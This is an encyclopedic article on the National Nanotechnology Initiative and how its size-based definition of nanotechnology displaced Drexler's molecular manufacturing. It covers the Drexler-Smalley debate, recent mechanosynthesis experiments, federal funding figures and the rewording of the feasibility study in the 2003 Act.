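# The National Nanotechnology Initiative and the redefinition of nanotechnology

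## What Drexler proposed and why chemists disputed it

The National Nanotechnology Initiative is the United States programme that coordinates research on very small structures across federal agencies. President Bill Clinton announced it in 2000, and Congress established it in law in 2003. The programme uses "nanotechnology" to mean almost any research on matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. *Identifying Nanotechnology in Society* (Tahan, 2006) describes a nanometre, a billionth of a metre, as about ten hydrogen atoms laid side by side. The word had reached the public earlier with a much narrower meaning. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler used it for machines that would build products by placing molecules one at a time, exactly where a design called for them. Most of the Initiative's money went instead to materials science, chemistry, electronics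 and biomedicine. Some people who work on AI safety now cite the episode as a warning that a field can lose its original goal while keeping its name.

Drexler came to call his own proposal molecular manufacturing. "Molecular nanotechnology" and "atomically precise manufacturing" are other names for the same idea.

### Building by position

Chemists ordinarily mix reactants in a fluid, where random motion makes the molecules collide in every possible orientation, and those able to react do so. Interviewed by Eisenhart (1992) in *Nanotechnology*, Drexler compared this to throwing parts in a box and shaking it. He wanted to replace the shaking with a machine that carries each reactive molecule to a chosen spot and pushes it into contact there. He called this mechanosynthesis in his technical book, *Nanosystems* (Drexler, 1992).

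A single operation means holding a molecule, positioning it, bonding it and letting it go. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle and his colleague S. P. Walch worked out one such operation by calculation in 1998. *Is the Revolution Real?*, a defence of the idea by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, describes the sequence. A tool holds a reactive carbon atom at its tip by a double bond. An arm carries the tool to a pair of atoms on a diamond surface, where the carbon bonds without an energy barrier. In the delicate release step, the tool twists through 90 degrees to break the weaker half of the double bond, then pulls away to break the other half, leaving the carbon atom on the surface.

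A factory would repeat such steps in enormous numbers. Drexler described the arrangement in an exchange of letters published with an introduction by Baum (2003) as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Conveyors would bring in molecules, the smallest devices would join them into small parts, and larger devices would join those into bigger ones until an object of ordinary size came out. Computers would direct the process. A moving part a million times smaller can cycle a million times faster, so the output per kilogram of machinery rises by the same factor. Drexler expected each device to perform millions of steps a second, about as reliably as a computer switches its bits. He needed that reliability because a finished product would contain on the order of 10²¹ distinct designed parts, by his estimate in *From Nanotech to Zettatech* (Drexler, 2003).

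The machinery would sit behind a gas-tight wall with no stray molecules inside. Drexler told Eisenhart that chemists often missed what this implied. They would call one of his structures unstable, meaning that two copies would react if they met in the wrong position, but inside the factory the copies would never meet.

### The assembler and the fear of grey goo

Drexler became famous for the assembler rather than the factory. *Engines of Creation* centred on this programmable molecular machine, which, in a phrase quoted in Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, could "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern". An assembler could also build another assembler. Without that ability the scheme would have had little practical use, since a single molecular machine can make only a tiny amount of material. Copying makes the number of assemblers grow exponentially.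 If each makes one copy of itself per round, a single assembler becomes about 10²¹ after seventy rounds.

The same arithmetic creates a danger, because nothing obvious would stop a machine that copies itself outdoors, unsupervised, from whatever lies around it. Drexler himself warned in 1986 that tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", as quoted in Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. People came to call this scenario "grey goo". Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wrote about such dangers in *Wired* in April 2000, and Michael Crichton based his novel *Prey* on them two years later.

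By then Drexler had changed the design. Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* describes the move from swarms of cooperating assemblers to a desktop apparatus about the size of a microwave oven, which would turn pure industrial chemicals into finished goods. The change was less complete than his supporters sometimes suggest. *Nanosystems* still contained a design for a minimal assembler, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, and Drexler continued to list "more nanofactories" among the things a nanofactory could make. But the new design dropped the free-living machine. A desktop factory that needs purified chemicals cannot consume a forest, even if it can build its own replacement. Drexler published a paper to that effect in June 2004. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported that he now held that large-scale molecular manufacturing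 did not need self-replicating machines, though he still thought runaway ones were physically possible. The correction came eighteen years after his original warning, which the public already knew.

### The word before 2000

Drexler popularised the term nanotechnology but did not coin it, although he told his critic Richard Smalley in 2003 that he had "introduced" it in the mid-1980s. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used it in 1974, in a sentence quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. Taniguchi wrote that factories already used "micro-technology" for finishing a surface to within a micrometre, so finishing to within one nanometre would be "Nano-technology". He meant cutting and polishing large pieces of material to a very fine tolerance. Because he used the word for a standard of smallness, whatever the method, his sense of it is closer to the later federal definition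 than Drexler's is.

Drexler kept the nanometre as the measure but changed the method. *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2023), a reissue of the 1986 book, contrasts "bulk technology", which runs from flint chips to silicon chips and handles atoms in large groups, with "molecular technology", which handles them individually. It then uses "molecular technology" and "nanotechnology" interchangeably, because engineers measure molecules in nanometres. That was probably a mistake, or at least bad luck, because the word named a length and anyone who worked at that length could claim it.

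On 26 June 1992 Drexler testified to a Senate subcommittee under Al Gore, who within days became Bill Clinton's running mate. Reason's *It's a Small, Small World* describes the hearing. Gore understood the idea fairly well, saying that existing industry takes a substance in bulk and whittles it down, whereas Drexler would start from the molecule. Asked how long it would take, Drexler answered that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for major applications. In 2007, fifteen years later, no such applications were in sight. Drexler's prepared statement was headed "Molecular Nanotechnology", with the adjective distinguishing his proposal from broader uses of the word. In the interview with Eisenhart later that year he complained that since 1986 people had applied "nanotechnology" alone "to anything on a nanometer scale", and that it had become a "sexy" new label for conventional microtechnology.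 He called his own proposal molecular manufacturing in that interview, a usage he dates to the early 1990s in *From Nanotech to Zettatech*.

The broad sense of "nanotechnology" spread even among people who liked Drexler. In November 1993 Rice University announced its own "nanotechnology initiative", backed by Smalley. Five years later, the Foresight Institute's own conference had sessions on carbon nanotubes, molecular wires, biological motors and nanofabrication, and more than 120 of its roughly 300 registrants came from universities and government laboratories. *Moses of the Nanoworld* (MIT Technology Review, 1999) describes Drexler at the podium angrily denying that any controversy existed, while Smalley called him "almost a bystander" in the field. The National Nanotechnology Initiative entrenched a broader usage that had begun at least eight years earlier.

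### Fingers

Drexler had met sceptics from the start. Some invoked Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, others the constant jostling of molecules, and a Stanford engineer told the magazine Reason that Drexler was "too far out". This general complaint lost force in 1989, when researchers at IBM dragged 35 xenon atoms across a surface to spell the company's name. Smalley's criticism was more specific, and he was harder to dismiss because he had won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, the hollow carbon molecules, and had become a leading advocate of the federal programme. He had also been, in his own words, "a fan" who gave copies of Drexler's books to Rice's governors.

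In September 2001 Smalley published *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* in Scientific American, answering "never" to the question of when Drexler's robots would arrive. Finney (2001), in *Re*, a mailing-list message, reproduces the core of the argument. The strength of a chemical bond depends on the exact position and identity of all the atoms close by. Smalley reasoned that to insert one atom correctly, a machine must therefore control every nearby atom, with a separate manipulator for each. The "fat fingers" problem is that the manipulators are themselves made of atoms, so they will not all fit in a region about one nanometre across. The "sticky fingers" problem is that the atom will often cling to the manipulator, so the machine cannot release it in the right spot. Smalley called both problems fundamental and thought that only "magic fingers" could get round them.

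Both objections assume that a machine must take hold of atoms one by one. Drexler denied this in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed on 1 December 2003 with three further letters. He wrote that he proposed to position reactive *molecules*, and that "like enzymes and ribosomes, proposed assemblers neither have nor need these 'Smalley fingers.'" The ribosome, the structure in living cells that makes proteins, joins amino acids in a set order into a chain in which every atom has its proper place, without ever gripping an individual atom. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that "atomically precise" describes the product and not the way of making it. In his second letter, Drexler added that the atoms within a reacting molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing else needs to hold them.

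Drexler also called Smalley's version a straw man, which is not quite fair. *Engines of Creation* described bonding atoms in nearly any stable pattern, and most readers understood this as building "atom by atom". Drexler later told the funder Open Philanthropy that the phrase was a "technically inaccurate popularization". Smalley may also have been thinking of an idea of his own from the years when he admired Drexler, when he hoped to use a pair of carbon nanotubes as "nanofingers" to pick things up like chopsticks.

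### Water, and the length of the list

Smalley began his reply with an apology, then raised a different objection. He agreed that the assembler could do precise chemistry if it used something like an enzyme, but he asked where the enzymes would come from and how the machine would detect and replace damaged ones. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water and so cannot build anything that water would attack. He added that biology makes no silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. Drexler's machine, he concluded, was either limited to the materials of living things or relied on a dry chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries". He asked Drexler to describe that chemistry.

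Drexler answered mostly with engineering. He said the factory would contain no enzymes or living cells. Computers and spare parts would handle control and error correction, and positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. If a step gave the wrong product, the designer would change the conditions ("different positions, reactants, adjacent groups") or pick another target. He referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for details, but he did sketch a route from existing laboratories. Self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into ordered structures without a machine to place them, would yield the first crude machines in solution, and those would help to build better ones. He insisted that a collection of uncoordinated science projects would never reach that goal.

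Smalley's last letter is remembered for its closing charge that Drexler and those around him had "scared our children", but it also contains his best technical argument. He wrote that pushing two molecules together along a few directions no more guarantees the right reaction than pushing a boy and a girl together makes them fall in love. Specifying the shape, position and orientation of a twenty-atom molecule takes sixty coordinates, and an arm that moves and turns the molecule as a unit sets only six of them. The forces on the atoms determine the other fifty-four. Drexler's proposal depended on these forces moving the atoms of well-chosen molecules to the right places. Smalley argued that the reactions for which this happens reliably would make up "a very, very short list", and that a longer list would need enzyme-like tools and therefore a liquid.

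Drexler won the argument about fingers. The ribosome settles it, and Smalley offered little defence of his original claim, instead extending it to larger building blocks and then asking about enzymes. Smalley's general rule that enzymes need water was wrong. Foresight Institute cites 1984 work by Zaks and Klibanov showing that many enzymes function in organic solvents without water, and some enzymes can act on vapours with no liquid at all. These findings do not show, however, that any tool, wet or dry, can build diamond or silicon parts to order.

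Only experiments could settle how long the list was. In 2003 Drexler's side had only calculations, and the National Research Council's reviewers also wanted experiments when they assessed feasibility in 2006. The relevant experiments have come recently from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose papers list Freitas and Merkle among their authors. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes the company's method, which stands tall tool molecules on one silicon surface and moves a second, flat silicon surface against them. The first result was the removal of single hydrogen atoms. Using several tools in succession on the same spot was one of the remaining challenges.

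In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues met that challenge in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They covered a silicon surface with hydrogen, exposed two silicon atoms, pressed a tool carrying a pair of carbon atoms against the gap at zero voltage, and drew it back. The carbon pair stayed in the intended position in 184 of 197 attempts. The process used no liquid, and nothing held the neighbouring atoms. Three more transfers, each with a fresh tool, produced an eight-carbon pattern, with success rates of 97, 92 and 84 per cent.

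Getting the tool to release its carbon was a real problem, though not a fundamental one. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on bare silicon the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The carbon's bond to the tool and its new bond to the surface are almost equally strong (5.21 and 5.18 electronvolts), so either may break. When the team replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon, which bonds more strongly, and shortened the tool's legs, the new tool pulled out a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. Drexler had said in 2003 that the remedy for a wrong product was to change the reactants or the adjacent groups, and both teams did that.

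These results are far from a working factory. If the four steps of the eight-carbon pattern fail independently, the whole sequence succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. Cowie and colleagues worked at four degrees above absolute zero and used a laboratory microscope for positioning. The company's published list of reactions covers removing hydrogen, removing silicon and adding carbon in pairs. It is longer than it was in 2003 but could still be called short by Smalley's standard.

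## How a definition by size and federal money widened the word

While Drexler and the chemists argued about molecular machines, Mihail Roco, an official at the National Science Foundation, was assembling a federal programme that would also use the word "nanotechnology". The foundation pays for much of American university research. Roco, a mechanical engineer, joined it in 1990 and helped to start a small programme on making nanometre-sized particles. In *Will Small be Beautiful?*, a history of how the Initiative won its money, McCray (2005) presents Roco as wanting to rid nanotechnology of its wilder claims and make it a national priority. Staff from several agencies began meeting in November 1996, and the group gained official status in September 1998, with Roco as chair. On 11 March 1999 he spent two hours presenting a plan, costing about $500 million in its first year, to Clinton's science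 adviser, Neal Lane, and an economic aide, Thomas Kalil. They chose it over the competing proposals.

### Three tests

A programme spread across many agencies needed a common definition, and Roco's group settled on one in 1999. The Initiative later drew three tests from this definition, which the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) lists. The work must deal with matter at the level of atoms, molecules or very large molecules, roughly 1 to 100 nanometres in length. It must create or use structures, devices or systems that have novel properties and functions because of their small size. It must also involve the ability to control or manipulate matter on the atomic scale.

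Because the definition required control, it excluded things that are nanoscale by accident. The Lycurgus Cup, a fourth-century glass vessel in the British Museum, owes its strange optical properties to nanometre-sized particles of gold-silver alloy, which McCray describes as haphazardly dispersed through the glass. The particles are small enough and their effect is novel enough to qualify, but the glassmakers did not control them.

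The definition began to affect federal budgeting when the Office of Management and Budget, which assembles the president's budget, issued its own version to the agencies. They used it to decide which of their projects to report as nanotechnology, and people call the total spending they reported the Initiative's budget. The Initiative itself funds no research. Each agency pays for work that serves its own mission, such as medicine, weapons or energy.

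The budget office's wording, which the National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002) reproduces, was looser and did not separately require atomic-scale control. It listed "manipulate" alongside "model", "create", "characterize" and "use". When researchers built small structures into larger objects, control had only to "remain at the nanometer scale".

Two projects show how much difference this makes. Suppose one laboratory is developing a window coating filled with particles 30 nanometres across, and another is repeating Cowie and colleagues' mechanosynthesis experiment, which placed pairs of carbon atoms on silicon.

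The coating meets the size requirement, and it also meets the novelty requirement if its particles handle light differently from the bulk material, which is the usual reason for making them small. Atomic-scale control is harder to show. The chemists control the particles' average diameter and the film's thickness, but not the position of individual atoms, so a strict reader could exclude their work. They would not have this difficulty under the budget office's version.

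The mechanosynthesis project meets the definition's requirement for control more clearly than almost anything else in chemistry. It also meets the size requirement, because the definition covers work at the atomic level and its lower limit is approximate. The novelty requirement is harder to meet. Molecular manufacturing was supposed to yield products of ordinary size, and a large diamond part would not owe any novel properties to being small. But the definition also counts novel functions, and a tool can set down two carbon atoms in one place only because its working end is the size of a molecule.

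Both projects therefore qualify, so the definition did not ban molecular manufacturing. Read strictly, the three tests suited Drexler's proposal better than they suited coatings. Agencies and reviewers kept his proposal out later, through their decisions about which research to invite and which applicants to believe.

The Initiative later dropped the test that favoured him. *A better nanotechnology definition*, a post on the Foresight Institute's website, complains that a single sentence had replaced the three parts. It defined nanotechnology as "the understanding and control of matter" at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, "where unique phenomena enable novel applications". The post blames "a distributive coalition", an alliance whose members stay together to share out money. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget*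 (2026) uses nearly the same sentence and gives smart windows with nanoscale coatings as an example.

### Feynman's atoms

Clinton announced the programme on 21 January 2000 at the California Institute of Technology, in front of a picture of the western hemisphere made of gold atoms. The location was fitting because Richard Feynman, a Caltech physicist, had given an after-dinner talk in Pasadena in 1959 about building things on a very small scale. In *Remarks at the California Institute of Technology in Pasadena, California*, Clinton (2000) recalled Feynman's question about what would happen if people could "arrange the atoms one by one the way we want them". The official transcript attributes the question to "Richard Symonds", but the prepared text (White House, 2000) names Feynman and includes a guide to pronouncing his name.

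Drexler claimed the same talk as the origin of his own proposal, and the administration's language was sometimes very close to his. Budget documents quoted by SpaceNews defined the essence of nanotechnology as "the ability to work at the molecular level, atom by atom". Roco's group titled its public brochure *Nanotechnology: Shaping the World Atom by Atom*. Lane had told a House subcommittee in 1998 about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea that McCray traces directly to Drexler's writings. In McCray's view, Drexler and his allies brought the subject to policy makers' attention, and the policy makers then funded more conventional research.

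Clinton's speech took its general idea from Feynman, but its examples came from research already under way. He asked his audience to imagine materials with ten times the strength of steel, the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and the detection of tumours only a few cells across. A materials scientist, an electronics engineer and a cancer researcher could each have recognised a goal of their own field, and none would have needed a machine that positions molecules.

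### New money and old work

The first request was for $497 million in the 2001 fiscal year, up from $270 million. The White House's *President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) said the programme would build on existing ones and promised roughly 70 per cent of the new funding to universities. The National Science Foundation was to receive the largest increase, from $97 million to $217 million.

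Congress gave somewhat less. In the National Research Council's table, spending was $255 million in 1999, $270 million in 2000 and $464 million in 2001. The 1999 and 2000 sums predate the Initiative, so they cover only research that agencies were already supporting. A 1997 workshop that Roco helped to organise had put that year's federal spending at $115 million, so the total more than doubled in the two years before 1999, before the Initiative began. Some of the rise may have been real growth, and some may have come from counting more kinds of research as nanotechnology, but the published totals do not separate the two.

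A scientist who already worked on small particles or thin films had an obvious reason to adopt the new label. The chemist Mark Ratner, who had written an introductory book on nanotechnology, said in the 2003 article *"Nano" a Gigantic Label* that researchers in chemistry, biology and materials science were using the name to dress up their work. Drexler was harsher in the same article, calling the word "little more than a marketing term". The old work generally met the definition, so scientists could relabel it without lying.

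The best figure for how much of the growth came from existing research covers only one year's increase. Congress raised the initiative's total by about $140 million for 2002, and agency representatives told the National Research Council's reviewers that 25 to 30 per cent of this, or $35 million to $42 million, came from reclassifying or reallocating existing research. The share appears to be higher in the 2003 request, which was $105 million above the 2002 estimate. Officials said that only the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health had any new funding in their increases, and those two agencies accounted for $24 million of the rise. More than three-quarters of it was therefore at agencies that were apparently moving or renaming money they already had.

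By 2006 the Initiative's agencies planned to spend $1,054 million. *A Matter of Size* lists $234 million for fundamental phenomena, $228 million for nanomaterials and $244 million for devices and systems. Nanomanufacturing, the category whose name is closest to Drexler's goal, got the smallest share, $47 million. Even that money was for nanoscale manufacturing in general.

Spending from 2001 to 2015 came to $20.9 billion. The National Science and Technology Council now puts the total since 2001 at nearly $47 billion, including the president's request for 2026. Agencies spent $2,248.3 million in 2024 and an estimated $2,122.4 million in 2025. The National Institutes of Health accounted for more than a third of the 2025 estimate. The request for 2026 was $1,449.1 million, almost a third lower, and would cut the National Science Foundation's funding from $403.9 million to $131.1 million.

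These totals still depend on what agencies choose to count. NASA's figures in the 2026 supplement include the work of its science division, which earlier reports had left out. But the chart of annual spending excludes $4.95 billion in supplemental investments that the government's biomedical preparedness agency made between 2020 and 2022. That is more than the Initiative spent in 2024 and 2025 combined. The totals are therefore a poor guide to how much research exists because of the Initiative, and they do not show how much of it served Drexler's goal.

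### Capture

Drexler argued in *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding* (2004) that Feynman's vision of machines that build with atomic control had made nanotechnology a buzzword and started an international race. In his account, a much broader definition then let specialists in unrelated fields share the glamour, and they formed a coalition around the funding. The coalition's leaders misunderstood the original idea, doubted it, and feared that public worry about its dangers would threaten their budgets. They therefore tried to narrow the definition to exclude the vision that had made the word famous.

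The reviewers' figures and Ratner's remark support the claim that the word broadened. The claim that it also narrowed is harder to document, because no official definition ever excluded molecular manufacturing. Instead, prominent people, above all Smalley, declared the idea impossible. Drexler regarded Smalley's objections as misdirected.

In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall turns the complaint into a general theory that public money damages the research fields it is meant to help. He argues that once the government offered large sums for nanotechnology, academics had to compete for them, and discrediting a rival approach was easier than making progress. In his account, established researchers could take both the name and the money. Hall is a research fellow of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing and so has an interest in the dispute, but his theory does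 explain why people who had won the money might keep attacking someone who had received none.

His account fits the dates less well. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (Bayesian Investor), by a reviewer of Hall's book, says Drexler's meaning was standard for a decade after 1986, until mainstream authorities co-opted the word. But Drexler was already complaining about the broader use by 1992. Federal money did not start that use, though it later made it much more profitable.

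### Joy's essay

The supposed motive for the attack is fear, and the evidence usually cited is Bill Joy's *Wired* essay of April 2000, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which warned of grey goo and urged a moratorium on further research. Joy had co-founded Sun Microsystems, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. The essay also came at a bad time for Roco. Congress was still considering the first budget, and at a Senate hearing in May the chairman, Christopher Bond, spoke of the "hysteria and fear" around genetically modified food.

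McCray found no direct evidence that the essay influenced the congressional debate over funding that summer. He records objections from some Republicans, who thought that a programme run by several agencies would be hard to manage and would duplicate research, and from supporters of a larger National Science Foundation budget, who opposed taking funds from the foundation's existing work. One participant told McCray that vocal support from industry, especially the semiconductor companies, had been critical in winning Congress over. Congress then approved most of the funding request.

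The Foresight Institute holds that Smalley attacked molecular manufacturing in 2001 because Joy had made it a threat to government funding. That is plausible, and it fits Smalley's later charge that Drexler had frightened children. Companies had a similar interest. Salon (2003) reported that the new nanotechnology businesses, which a trade group counted at more than 1,000, preferred to talk about specific present uses and did not want to hear much about a manufacturing revolution or rampaging nanobots.

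But Joy's essay cannot have caused the exclusion. Roco's group wrote its definition in 1999, and Smalley was already dismissing Drexler that year. In 1991 a critic had told *Science* that "you might as well call it nanoreligion". Scientists had been distancing themselves from Drexler for most of a decade before his idea could lose them a federal programme, though the essay gave them a stronger reason to do so loudly.

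### Growth from existing science

A less sinister explanation is that laboratories were already doing this kind of research and had begun to relabel it before the Initiative. In 1978, eight years before Drexler used the word in *Engines of Creation*, the National Science Foundation began funding a facility at Cornell University where researchers made very small structures. McCray notes that the facility originally had "submicron structures" in its name and became the National Nanofabrication Facility in 1988.

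People in such laboratories wanted steadier support. *Nano-Bio-Genesis* (2007), a case study of the field's rise, says they had relied on intermittent grants from general programmes, with no promise of continuity. Budgets for physics, chemistry and engineering had stagnated during the 1990s, and the Initiative was a way to raise them. Smalley told senators in April 2000 that basic sciences such as physics and chemistry were at its core. The following month, APS News' *Physicists Urged to Rally in Support of Proposed Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) opened with Feynman's talk and asked American physicists to campaign for the Initiative. One editorial that McCray quotes suggested the Initiative might be among "the most brilliant coups in the marketing of basic research" since Richard Nixon's war on cancer.

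On this account the coalition was real, but Drexler was not its target. Its members wanted money for what they already did, and a definition by size was politically useful because it included nearly all of them. Foresight Institute's *The nanotechnology we were promised* raises a question that this account still leaves open: why, if the research deserved support under any name, did its backers pick one that was bound to raise false hopes? Probably the hopes helped to sell it. The same post insists that "not one cent" of the money had been wasted, and Drexler called the short-term work "well worth doing". Their complaint was that it had displaced the development of molecular machines.

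Roco could reply that the plan included the machines. He sorted future products into four generations. Passive nanostructures, such as coatings, would come first, then active ones that change their state during use, then systems made of many nanoscale parts, and finally molecular nanosystems, in which individual molecules would serve as working devices. In other planning documents, the National Research Council found a "Grand Challenge" for materials that are correct at the level of single atoms and molecules, and an intention to produce "a blueprint for the development of nanomachines" some time after 2006.

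The plan's inclusion of molecular nanosystems is good evidence that there was no ban, but only weak evidence of a serious effort. A molecular nanosystem is a product that chemists might make by self-assembly, without building Drexler's factory. The plan also put molecular nanosystems last, and agencies with their own missions had little reason to pay for the intermediate machines. Adam Keiper concluded in The New Atlantis that no federal research money had gone to the kind of nanotechnology Drexler proposed.

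The hardest part of the dispute is whether more money would have helped. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* concedes that the back-room politics Keiper and Drexler describe may all have happened, but doubts that a shortage of funds explains the shortage of experiments. Reviewers in 2000 had only calculations to judge, so they could reject a proposal on its merits without caring who got to define nanotechnology. Yet a field that cannot get grants will also have few experiments to show. An independent technical study could have helped to separate the effects of weak evidence and lack of funding. Congress nearly ordered such a study of molecular manufacturing in 2003, but a late change to the bill made self-assembly the subject instead.

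## The 2003 Act, the altered feasibility study and the expert reviews

Drexler's supporters asked for the study themselves. On 9 April 2003 Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, testified to the House of Representatives about the benefits and risks of nanotechnology. According to the House Science Committee's summary of the hearing, she suggested that the technical community study the feasibility of what nanotechnology might do. The committee was working on H.R. 766, a bill to give the Initiative a basis in law. On 1 May it accepted by voice vote an amendment by David Wu of Oregon that ordered a feasibility study and another by Brad Sherman of California that ordered a safety study. In its report on the bill, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), the committee calls them studies "on molecular manufacturing and safe nanotechnology".

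The Congressional Record (2003) for 7 May prints Wu's clause under the heading "Study on Molecular Manufacturing". Reviewers from the National Academy of Sciences were to examine the existing technology, the main scientific and technical barriers, and research that might help overcome them. They were then to seek a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If they thought it was, they had to estimate when it might become possible on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda. That agenda could have given Drexler his first official plan for getting from existing laboratories to his factory.

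Members who spoke that day praised the bill in sweeping terms. Ralph Hall of Texas said that people stood at the threshold of an age in which materials could be "fashioned atom by atom". The New Atlantis later cited remarks like his as evidence that Congress had molecular manufacturing in mind. This is doubtful for most members, because Roco's own brochure had used the same phrase for the whole Initiative. Sherman, however, did know the difference. He mentioned molecular manufacturing by name in his speech, and he had just spent two days at a Foresight Institute conference, where he talked at length with Drexler. The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19, according to NIH's legislative summary, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*.

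### Three inserted words

The Senate's own bill, S. 189, contained no feasibility study when Ron Wyden introduced it in January or when the commerce committee reported it in September. The Congressional Record (2003) for 18 November prints both versions and a third, which the Senate passed that day. The third version came from an amendment by Wyden and George Allen and included a study of "molecular self-assembly". Semiconductor Digest's *U.S. House sends nanotechnology bill to Bush for expected signature* reported that the two chambers had negotiated the text over the previous two months. The wording therefore almost certainly changed between mid-September and 18 November.

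The House accepted the Senate's text by voice vote on 20 November, according to NIH's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*. President George W. Bush signed it on 3 December. The table compares the House committee's bill with the law (U.S. Congress, *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, 2003).

| | House bill, May 2003 | The 2003 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Heading of the study | Molecular manufacturing | Molecular self-assembly |
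| Further instructions | Examine technology, barriers and research; seek a consensus; if feasible, give a timescale and a research agenda | None |
| Deadline | Three years after enactment | Part of the first general review, due by 10 June 2005 |
| Molecular manufacturing in the safety study | One of seven listed topics | Absent; the other six topics remain, some reworded |

The negotiators kept Wu's key sentence almost intact. His clause had asked whether "the manufacture of materials and devices at the molecular scale" was technically feasible, and the 2003 Act inserts "molecular self-assembly for" before those words. The negotiators also dropped "distribution of molecular manufacturing development" from the topics of Sherman's safety study, so the phrase "molecular manufacturing" occurs nowhere in the text that the Senate passed. Its removal from two separate studies looks deliberate, though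 a single substitution might have been a careless attempt to shorten the bill.

The substitution mattered because self-assembly already worked. Soap molecules arrange themselves into films, and matching strands of DNA pair up. Chemists could coat gold with an orderly layer one molecule thick by dipping it in the right solution. None of these processes used a machine to position molecules, which was the disputed part of Drexler's proposal. A review committee could therefore answer yes to the new question without addressing the old one. The new question was still partly open, since nobody knew how complicated a self-assembled device could become.

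### Modzelewski's explanation

The NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, had backed the bill, and Wyden cited its support on the Senate floor. James Pethokoukis of *U.S. News & World Report* asked the group's head, Mark Modzelewski, why the law called for a study of something scientists had already shown to be possible. Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* reproduces the reply. Modzelewski agreed that "we already know what the bill asks for is possible" and said the study would show to what extent. He added that it might look at some aspects of molecular manufacturing, but "knowing the parties influencing the study, I doubt it". He said neither legitimate scientists nor, in the end, Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

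The Foresight Institute asked how this fitted with the cover of *Chemical & Engineering News*, which had featured the technology that week. Rawstern (2003), the editor of the website Nanotechnology Now, wrote that the law was great for nanoscale technology but deliberately excluded the molecular kind. He thought the alliance had chosen its message badly and might alienate the businesses that supported it.

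A magazine cover shows only that chemists found the quarrel interesting. The legislative history is a better objection, because a House committee had adopted the original study without a recorded vote against it, and the bill then passed by a very wide margin. Most members had probably given the clause little thought, but that does not mean Congress rejected it.

Distaste for science fiction does not explain the deletion either, because the safety study in the 2003 Act still covers self-replicating nanoscale machines, their release into natural environments, and the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence. A separate section, on the programme's general duties, requires the programme to consider artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". The negotiators kept these alarming subjects but removed the question of whether a factory would work, along with the instruction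 to recommend research if it would. This is what one would expect if they were protecting a research budget from a rival claim, as Drexler believed. The evidence is circumstantial, however, and while it suggests a motive, it does not identify anyone who acted on it.

Pethokoukis described the change slightly differently, writing that a "savvy bill writer" seemed to have substituted "assembly" for "replication". The texts do not support his version. Replication was in Sherman's safety study and stayed there, and Wu's feasibility clause never included it.

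No public document identifies who inserted the words. Ted Stevens told the Senate that a specific authorisation for the National Institutes of Health had been removed from the bill at the request of House colleagues, and he and Wyden used floor time to establish that the bill covered biotechnology. No senator gave a similar explanation for the feasibility study. Ernest Hollings thanked six staff members from other offices for putting the bill together, and members and staff of the House committee had also taken part. Any of them could have drafted the phrase, on their own initiative or at someone's request.

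John Sununu's speech suggests an innocent explanation for some of the changes. He complained that the bill's many reports overlapped and took money from research, and his reservations had shaped the negotiations. A drafter trying to satisfy him might have cut Wu's detailed instructions and merged the study into the general review, but that would not explain the three new words. Modzelewski's remarks show that the leader of an influential lobby understood the effect of the change and welcomed it, but not that he caused the change.

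### The 2006 review

The National Research Council's committee published its answer in *A Matter of Size* in 2006, about a year after the statutory deadline. It first addressed self-assembly, though it could have confined itself to that question. It found self-assembly feasible for making simple materials and devices, but thought simple self-assembly was unlikely to succeed in making complex products in large quantities, because each additional part brings another chance of error.

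The committee then considered what it called "site-specific chemistry for large-scale manufacturing", which in practice meant Drexler's proposal. The changed wording did not keep molecular manufacturing out of the review, so Modzelewski's prediction was wrong on that point. But the change removed the rest of Wu's clause, so the committee had no instruction to estimate a date or lay out a research agenda. It covered the subject in part of one chapter of a general review of the Initiative instead of in a separate study.

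The committee accepted that the technical case in *Nanosystems* drew on established science but found it hard to classify. Scientists normally try to discover things, and engineers normally design things that people can build fairly soon, but Drexler had analysed machines that nobody could yet build. The committee compared this with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on reaching space by rocket, which rockets later did, and with present-day studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

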